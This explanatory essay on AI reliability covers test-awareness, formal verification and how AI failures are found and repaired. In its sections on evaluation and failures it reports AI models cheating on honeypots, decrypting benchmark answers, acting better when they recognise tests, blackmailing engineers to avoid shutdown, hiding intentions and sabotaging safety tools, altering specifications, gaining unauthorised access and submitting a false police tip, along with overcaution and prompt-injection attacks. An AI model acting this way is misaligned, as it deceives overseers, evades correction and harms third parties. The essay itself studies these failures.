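*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

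Fable 5.2 also cheated least across peralice's whole set of honeypots, in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it still exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. A developer who had seen only the honeypot results would probably have thought the model more honest than it was.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. In both settings, an agent on a long task encountered something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide what to do. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

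Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents different things about the evaluation. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling the agents what it really measured improved their results substantially, and telling them something false about its purpose made them substantially worse. This may also explain peralice's result, since the extra line said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose.

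Tests of ability have a related problem because a model can find the answers without doing the intended work. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, found that in one programming task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, so its score depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating.

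Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test, would show no failures in a million trials if it recognised every one. The rule of three would then support a claim of better than 99.999% reliability, although the agent is only 99% reliable in ordinary use. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

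This is a difference in kind, and the engineer's reply does not fully answer it, but developers can reduce it by making tests more like real use. An airline could give a new refund agent copies of live requests without carrying out its decisions, so that the agent's first input is the same as it would be in service. After that, the testers have to simulate the booking system's replies, and any mistake in the simulation could reveal the test. They also have to stage very rare or dangerous situations, such as an agent discovering that it could disable its own monitoring, because they can't wait for live examples. A staged emergency is probably easier for a model to recognise as a test than a copied refund request.

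## What can be proved about programs and about neural networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification and having a computer check the proof. A proof covers every input, including those no tester would think of, so it would hold whether or not an AI agent recognised a test. Programmers have verified some systems software this way, though until recently it took great effort. They can prove much less about trained models.

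### Proving one line of code

The line that broke binary search makes a small example. Given a lower position *l* and an upper position *h*, the program must find a position *m* between them. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, so the specification is:

For all whole numbers *l* and *h* with 0 ≤ *l* ≤ *h* ≤ 2,147,483,647, the result satisfies *l* ≤ *m* ≤ *h*.

The repaired line computes *m* = *l* + (*h* − *l*)/2, rounding the half down. The proof has three steps:

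1. The difference *h* − *l* is between 0 and 2,147,483,647, so the computer can store it correctly.
2. Half the difference, rounded down, is between 0 and *h* − *l*.
3. Adding *l* gives a result between *l* and *h*, which the computer can also store.

These three steps cover all of the roughly 2.3 billion billion possible pairs of positions, far too many to test one by one.

For the faulty line, *m* = (*l* + *h*)/2, the proof fails at the first step because *l* + *h* can be too large to store. But it succeeds if the person writing it forgets this limit and treats the positions as ordinary integers, which can be any size. The textbook's author probably did this, and so gave a valid proof about a computer that can store any integer, which no real computer can.

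### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known proof about an operating system concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the machine and leaves jobs such as running the file system to other programs. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished proving that seL4's C code always follows its specification, which means, among other things, that the kernel never crashes.

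The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, which is close to raw machine instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is itself 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years. In the breakdown given by NICTA (2009), the first version in C took two weeks, and debugging and testing took two months. Proving things about the kernel took 12 person-years, and building general tools for such proofs took another 10. (The figure people usually quote for the verification is 20.)

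Testing found 16 bugs, and verification found another 160 in the C code and about 300 in the design and the specification. The comparison favors verification because far more work went into it, but two months of testing had missed most of those 160 bugs in a very small program.

If verification took 20 person-years for every 7,500 lines, verifying the million lines of Multics would have taken nearly 2,700 person-years, compared with about 150 to design and program it before it opened. Reusing the tools would have reduced the effort, but connections between parts would probably have increased it. Verification was relatively less expensive for software that had to be very reliable anyway. The essay *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost of seL4 well below that of traditional high-assurance software, and at two to three times that of ordinary software.

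CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the original program says. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. The proof is eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert against ordinary compilers by generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. CompCert's bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011 its development version was the only compiler for which they could find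 no wrong code, after about six years of processor time. This is unusually good evidence that a proof's guarantees hold in practice, because the testers had no stake in CompCert and used the same method on its rivals.

### What the proofs assume

The bugs in CompCert illustrate the main weakness of formal verification, which is that a proof always rests on things nobody has proved. Engineers call these the trusted computing base. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues assumed that the kernel's compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct.

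In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for mistakes in such assumptions. They examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system, and the others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

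So the proofs had narrowed the area where faults occurred, which helps testers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for that area that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

People also often misunderstand how much of a system a proof covers. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core" processor components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that someone has run a computation correctly. After a bug appeared in the system, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong properties for certain parts of it.

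Programmers can remove the compiler from the trusted base, the software a proof assumes is correct, by proving properties of the machine code instead of the source code. This used to be too tedious to be practical, but language models can now do the tedious work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

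### What AI has changed

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models especially well. A model may produce nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, and the model can try again. Unlike a second model used as a grader, a proof checker does not share the first model's blind spots.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example so far, a project by Anthropic and a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software with generated input, much as Miller's group tested the Unix utilities. A short test program passes each input to a library, and a crash reveals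 a fault. Claude turned these tests into claims about every possible input and then proved them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the claim that 239 of these test programs will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not establish this. The work took a few weeks.

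The proofs have several limits:

- They cover the parts of a library that the test program calls, which may not be the whole library.
- They assume a single-threaded program, so they don't cover faults that depend on the timing of parallel operations.
- They apply to code compiled for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most computers use other processors.
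- Claude had to repair some of the libraries first, so those proofs don't apply to the versions people were already using.

A library can also satisfy the claim and still give wrong answers, because "never crashes" is a very weak specification. Its weakness is also why Claude could apply it to 123 libraries at once. Specifications of what a program should output are harder to find, but Claude used one for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program with a published standard. In another experiment, Claude wrote and verified an interpreter for part of the Python language. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the interpreter gave the same result as standard Python on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases. That test was still necessary because the proof only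 showed that the interpreter matched a written description of Python.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified a whole operating system kernel with the help of Claude. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like kernel for teaching that was not designed for verification. It is about the size of seL4 but also includes a file system and runs on several processors at once. The work took 102 days, or a little over half a person-year if both researchers worked full time. They still had to design the proof's overall argument, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their 50-odd-page paper.

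| Program | What the proof shows | Lines of proof | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The C code does what its specification says | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | The kernel never breaks its internal rules, and certain commands give only allowed output | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries (2026) | No crash on any input under 64 MB | about 180 million | a few weeks |

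The proofs in the table establish different properties, so the table doesn't measure exactly how much less human labour a proof now takes. The xv6 proof, for instance, shows that any response to a command will be allowed, but not that the system will ever respond. Still, the drop in labour is too large for these differences to explain most of it.

Google has applied similar methods to widely used software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved key security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Nobody has to read those lines, but the result is only as reliable as the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description it depends on.

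Kaashoek and Zeldovich thought they had proved that xv6's files survive a power failure, until they asked an agent near the end of the project whether all the work was complete. It told them that the theorem was vacuous, meaning true but useless. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every power failure, so there was no damage to recover from. The proof checker had accepted the proof because it was valid. An agent had recorded the assumption in a long design document that neither of them had read in full.

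Early in the project, agents also changed specifications to make proofs easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced this by putting specifications in separate files, so that agents could tell what not to change. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think the bottleneck has now moved from proofs to specifications and models of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to say which properties someone has proved. He points out that peer review and years of use by other researchers helped people trust seL4 and CompCert, and that AI now produces proofs far too quickly for either process to keep up.

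### Proofs about neural networks

A trained neural network is also a program, and a simple one, since it mostly multiplies and adds. Mathematicians can prove properties of it, but it is hard to find one that is both worth proving and feasible to prove.

Neural networks with a few meaningful inputs are the easiest to prove things about. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) studied experimental networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, the units that do its calculations, and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. One specification was that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

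Nobody can write a rule like that for a photograph of a cat, because nobody can define "cat" in terms of pixels. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image and a small number ε, and prove that the network gives the same label to every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε. This doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network will recognise the same cat from another angle. Local robustness also fits language badly, because changing "Friday AM" to "Friday morning" in a message to an airline keeps the meaning but isn't a small numerical change like a slight shift in pixel values.

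Most methods prove robustness by calculating bounds layer by layer. If each input *x*ᵢ to a neuron lies between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, the lowest possible weighted sum uses *l*ᵢ where the weight is positive and *u*ᵢ where it is negative, and the highest uses the reverse. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero, a step called ReLU, and pass the result to the next layer. If the final bounds show that the score for "cat" always exceeds the score for every other label, the proof is complete.

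These bounds are always safe but often too wide. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and a tiny network computes:

*a* = max(0, *x* + 2), *b* = max(0, *x* + 1), *y* = *a* − *b*

*a* lies between 1 and 3, and *b* between 0 and 2, so the calculated bounds for *y* = *a* − *b* are 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. *y* is actually always 1, because *a* and *b* rise and fall together, but the calculation treats them as independent. If a positive *y* means "cat", the method cannot prove that the answer is always "cat", even though it is. In a deep network, each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide and widens them further.

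Better methods track how each neuron depends on the input, so they can calculate that *y* = (*x* + 2) − (*x* + 1) = 1. This is exact only when ReLU always leaves a neuron's sum unchanged or always replaces it with zero. If the sum could be positive or negative, the method has to enclose ReLU's bent graph between straight lines. For max(0, *x*) with *x* between −1 and 1, the upper line is (*x* + 1)/2, which allows a value of 0.5 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 0. Larger networks usually have more of these uncertain neurons, and the errors add up.

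A verifier can remove the error by considering each uncertain neuron's positive and negative cases separately, but 30 uncertain neurons have up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Good verifiers rule out most of these without checking each one. However, Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Researchers compare their tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its networks have ranged from about 13,000 parameters, in the collision-avoidance networks, to 138 million, in VGG-16, an image classifier that the organisers included in 2022. For VGG-16, some tasks let only one pixel value change, while the hardest let all 150,528 change. The companies with the strongest language models don't publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot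 AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

Some guarantees are possible even for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. The method can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that small changes to the image would not alter that label, and it does not require looking inside the network. But faster methods of this kind would still prove only robustness, and even a perfect verifier would be of little use to the airline without a specification of which refunds are right.

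### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm in a year.

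An AI system could propose a plan, or a small program to control some equipment, and the verifier could check that proposal instead of analysing a trillion parameters. If the check failed, a simpler controller that engineers already trusted would take over. ARIA, a British government research agency, set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its director.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model or the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model connecting the symbols to the world. He thinks that nobody could model things like human biology in enough detail to rule out serious harm, or collect the accurate data such models would need.

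The refund agent is a small example of this problem. Suppose the airline refunds passengers who miss a flight because a relative has died. "Refund the passenger only if the relative really died" is a clear specification, but the agent sees only a message and perhaps a scanned death certificate. Proving that the agent complies would require a mathematical model of who forges certificates and how well.

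Supporters can answer that a world model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, as long as the proof holds for all of them. This is promising for a power grid, where engineers know the physics and can state safe limits for voltage and frequency. For a general assistant, a range wide enough to include everything users might do would probably make almost any useful action impossible to prove safe.

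A more modest reply is to leave the model unproved and prove things about the ordinary software around it. The airline's programmers could prove that no message from the model can cause a refund above $500. That proof would hold however the model behaved, even if it could recognise when it was being tested. The xv6 work includes a stronger example, a theorem about unverified programs run inside a sandbox, which restricts what they can do. The theorem guarantees that such a program cannot corrupt the kernel and can change files only through access it receives when it starts. This applies to every possible program, including one written by a hostile AI system.

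Such proofs limit the damage a model can do, but they don't make its decisions correct. The sandboxed program can still print anything on the screen, and the xv6 proof doesn't rule out one program observing another's data. A proved limit of $500 on each refund doesn't prevent a wrong refund of $300. It also doesn't prevent two refunds of $400 for the same ticket, unless the programmers thought to include that case.

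By late 2026 this modest version had become much more practical. A two-person team could verify a small kernel in a few months, which answers much of the old objection that proofs take too much work. But xv6, the Signal library and the 123 open-source libraries are all conventional programs, for which someone could write down what "correct" or "safe" meant. Keles expects writing such specifications to get harder the closer software comes to its users, just as a comfortable seat is harder to specify than a car's engine. On that view, almost everything a general assistant does would be hard to specify.

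## How AI systems fail and how they are repaired

When the refund agent pays a passenger who isn't owed a refund, the airline needs to know why the agent made the mistake and how to prevent it next time. Programmers have decades of practice at this with conventional software, and if a kernel crashes, they can usually find the faulty lines and replace them. A model's error can have a different kind of cause and need a different kind of repair. An outsider may also be able to provoke it more easily, and it may affect many copies of the system at once.

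### Finding the cause

When the Linux kernel crashes, it normally records the instruction it was executing and the chain of function calls that led there. This record may show only where the error surfaced, but a programmer who can reproduce the crash can trace it back to the fault.

AI products contain plenty of faults of this kind. In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the model:

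- A routing error sent some requests to servers that engineers had set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour.
- A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so a few people who asked questions in English got Thai characters in the answer.
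- A compiler fault sometimes gave completely wrong results when the software looked for the most probable tokens.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround that, without their knowing it, hid the compiler fault. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the deeper fault in the compiler. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, much like the faults Gray had studied at Tandem forty years earlier.

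The company's usual tests did not reveal the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. This tolerance is otherwise an advantage of language models, since one wrong number can crash a kernel. The servers were answering requests throughout. In Google's podcast episode *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, Anthropic's head of reliability argues that a fraud detector that calls every payment fraudulent "might as well be down" even if it is running, and that output quality is the only reliability target that makes sense for such systems.

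In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. That may well be right, but it's a hypothesis about training, and nobody can confirm it by pointing to a faulty line of code.

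Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had a whole section against sycophancy. But none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released a sycophantic model. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, while some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI relied on the users' judgement. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared the company's account of the failure to a good report on an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

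Some failures fall between the two kinds. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why the company's programming agent seemed to get worse in March and April 2026. First, Anthropic had set the model to reason less by default, which made it faster. Second, an ordinary bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which should have been deleted only once. Third, a line in the agent's standing instructions limited it to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in its final response.

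Anthropic had tested that line for weeks and found no harm. Engineers later removed instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that this one had lowered a score by 3%. They could delete it as easily as a line of code, but nobody could have predicted from reading it that shorter messages would make the model worse at programming, because the effect depended on the numbers the model had learned in training.

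### Changing anything changes everything

OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its model flatter users on a Friday. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Engineers also restore earlier versions of conventional software when an update fails. But doing so removes any improvements in the new version, and the training that produced the fault still needs correcting.

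That correction can be slow. Murphy and Underwood note that building a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months, and that changing the standing instructions or redoing some of the later training can still take days or weeks, including testing, which is mostly for side effects.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the underlying problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), with the phrase "changing anything changes everything". They were writing about machine-learning systems years before ChatGPT, and their point is easiest to see in a small one. Suppose a shop predicts its daily ice cream sales like this:

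sales = 5 × temperature + 0.5 × visitors to the beach

Suppose a shop predicts its sales by multiplying the temperature by 5 and the number of beach visitors by 0.5, then adding the results. If the beach gets ten visitors for every degree, a 30-degree day brings 300 visitors, and the shop predicts 150 + 150 = 300 sales. If someone removes the visitor count because the counter is unreliable, the prediction falls to 150. Retraining then has to double the weight on temperature from 5 to 10, even though the temperature data has not changed, because the two inputs carried overlapping information.

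In a language model, different tasks are entangled because they share the same numbers. Training on task A moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error on A. Call that error *L*_A. Its gradient, ∇*L*_A, is a list of slopes showing how fast the error rises as each number increases. One small training step of size η changes the error on some other task B by approximately:

Δ*L*_B ≈ −η (∇*L*_A · ∇*L*_B)

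The dot means multiplying each slope for A by the matching slope for B and adding the results. Suppose a tiny model has two numbers, and developers want to correct its refund decisions, for which the slopes are (3, 1). The slopes for seat changes are (2, −1), which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With a step size of 0.01, the repair also reduces the error on seat changes by about 0.05. The slopes for complaints are (−1, 1), which gives −2, so the repair increases the error on complaints by about 0.02. A real model has billions of numbers, and developers can't calculate this sum for a task they haven't thought of.

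Repairs to conventional software can also cause new faults, as one did in Linux in 2006. But a programmer can look up which other parts of a program use the changed code, and can often see that a repair cannot affect the rest. A model's developers, by contrast, have to rerun tests on everything they care about.

Side effects can also be much stranger than a slightly worse answer to a complaint. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on real programming exercises. The model learned to cheat on them and, without being trained to, also began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools.

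### When one change repairs many mistakes

The same sharing of numbers can also help developers. In up to 96% of runs in tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the same tests.

Anthropic first had to find out where the behaviour came from. Later training might have rewarded it by accident, or the model might have learned it from its original training text and later training failed to remove it. Experiments with a smaller model suggested that it came mainly from the original text. At the time, nearly all the later training on good conduct used ordinary chats, in which the model could not use tools or take actions. Developers can sometimes trace a model's fault to a stage of training, which is useful but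 less exact than tracing a software bug to a line of code.

Training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised people on their ethical dilemmas worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data, although these conversations looked very different from the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

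Repairing an AI model's behavior in one kind of situation can also change its behavior in others. For example, advice about human dilemmas changed how a model acted in dilemmas of its own. Patches to conventional code don't carry over in this way. Repairing binary search in Java's library did not fix the same fault in other people's programs. The carryover in AI models is the best evidence that AI might become reliable faster than we would expect from counting faults one by one.

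Models that score zero on the blackmail test may still misbehave in other situations, even if they did not recognise the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored close to zero, after training on artificial scenarios like those in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic has since described other case studies in which agents altered records and hid a change to a program. The company also says its checks cannot yet rule out that a model would choose to do something catastrophic.

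### Failures that someone provokes

Reliability figures apply only when requests arrive as they do in ordinary use, but an attacker can choose which requests to send. If an agent is 99.99% reliable in ordinary use and its failures all come from one kind of request, an attacker who discovers that kind can send only those requests and make the agent fail every time.

This is true of kernels as well, and attackers find new holes in conventional software all the time. But once developers know about a hole, they can close it more reliably in conventional software than in a language model. For example, databases were once commonly vulnerable to users typing text that would run as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the material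 it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model reliably keeps them apart.

Researchers have known for well over a decade that inputs can be designed to make neural networks fail. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. In September 2022 Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for the language-model version of this problem, in which text that a model reads makes it depart from its developer's instructions.

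By late 2025, both the researchers who attack AI systems and the companies that defend them were pessimistic about a complete solution to prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests, but those attacks had not been adapted to the defences. That December, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Murphy and Underwood call such attacks "currently not preventable in principle" and recommend several layers of protection, including live monitoring and rules that engineers can apply quickly.

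Limits in the surrounding software, such as the airline's $500 cap on refunds, still hold when someone manipulates the agent. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can spend money will need such limits for as long as its model can be manipulated.

### Copies that fail together

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts by having several do the same job. Suppose three agents judge each refund and the majority decides. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 0.03% of cases.

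Now suppose that 30% of each agent's errors come from something they all share, such as a misunderstanding of the refund policy. All three then fail together in 0.3% of cases, and the remaining independent errors bring the total to about 0.31%, ten times the previous error rate. Adding more agents of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 0.3%.

Identical copies of a conventional program also share all their faults. Three computers running the same faulty binary search would all crash on the same oversized list. Retrying failed operations got Tandem's systems past most of their remaining faults. Asking a language model the same question again can also help, because it picks tokens partly at random, but not when the model nearly always makes the same mistake, such as misreading "Friday AM".

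Having different people write the copies is only a partial safeguard, because their programs can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. Over a million test inputs, six versions never failed, and the worst failed about 1% of the time. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with roughly 126 expected if their errors had been independent. Eight versions failed on two of those inputs.

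Different companies train their language models on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

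That makes one strong model less useful for checking another. Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models also give better marks to models that resemble them. The 60% figure doesn't show how often two models are wrong at once, but an airline could measure that on its own refund requests. If two models rarely made the same mistake, a second opinion would still be worth paying for.

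A fault matters more when everyone uses the same system. A flattering human adviser misleads only his own clients, but OpenAI's flattering update reached ChatGPT's users in about two days. The repair reached them just as quickly, which is an advantage over having to retrain thousands of human advisers.

### Competent work towards the wrong result

An agent's failure can be harder to notice than a kernel crash, because the agent may appear to be doing its job well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases on real websites. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of a browsing tool. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes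 most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, indicating that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. No program had crashed, and the model had done what the exercise literally required.

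Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the report because Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring worked, and began changing the models' training.

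A more serious group of incidents combined an ordinary fault with a fault in the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet.

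Correcting the configuration would have prevented all four incidents, but the models also showed poor judgement by pursuing their assigned task when they should have abandoned it. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Anthropic also found that the models "never deviated" from trying to solve the exercise and sometimes tried to stop.

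Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million and found no others as severe. Fewer than 2% of those transcripts contained enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. In the rest, the model probably had no chance to do the same thing, so a rate calculated over all 481 million would understate how often it does this when it can.

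Persistence is hard to train away because it is often useful. An agent that tries another route when a tool breaks will finish more tasks, so developers want to keep that behavior while teaching the agent to stop when a website refuses access. Too much correction makes the agent overcautious. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. Anthropic blamed overcaution and denied degrading answers as it served them, but a spokesperson said it had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. Users cannot easily tell whether a poor answer comes from a fault, overcaution or a limit the company chose.

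### Five beliefs about bugs

In *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025), Boyd Kane lists five beliefs that he considers true of ordinary software but false of modern AI. The evidence supports some of the contrasts better than others:

| Belief | Conventional software | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the code cause the problems | Mostly true, though specifications can also be wrong | True of the surrounding software, mostly false of the trained model |
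| Careful reading can find the bug | True, but it can take decades | False of the model, though experiments can narrow down the cause |
| A fixed bug stays fixed | Usually true if programmers keep a test for it | Uncertain beyond the cases that developers test |
| The same input gives the same result | Often false when timing matters | Usually false, but developers can make it true at some cost in speed |
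| Developers can build what a specification describes | True if the specification is precise | Partly true for narrow tasks, not for general good conduct |

Kane's strongest contrast between AI and software is about reading, since nobody at OpenAI could have found GPT-4o's sycophancy by inspecting its weights. His weakest is about repeatability, and he concedes in a footnote that his generalisations about software do not hold for parallel and distributed programs.

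He argues that developers who retrain a model to fix a bug know only that the bad behaviour is gone for the prompts they tried. Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 supports this. Programmers can also wrongly believe they have fixed a bug in conventional code, as Anthropic's engineers did when they removed their workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. But they could eventually find and reproduce the real fault, which developers can't do when the fault is in a trained model.

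Kane also rejects the idea that AI will grow more reliable with age as developers fix its bugs. Age alone did little to make the Unix utilities more reliable. Developers also usually replace a language model within months, so a repair is useful in the long run only if it carries over to the next model, as training data and tests can. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI began adding checks for sycophancy to its release process, so that later models would have to pass them.

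## Self-driving cars from demonstration to service

Self-driving cars are the best test so far of how long it takes to make a learned system dependable when its failures can kill people. Engineers have taken them from demonstrations to a paid public service, so their history can be compared with the forecasts. Like AI agents, they combine trained neural networks with conventional code and have trouble with situations that nobody thought to test.

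### Forecasts and outcomes

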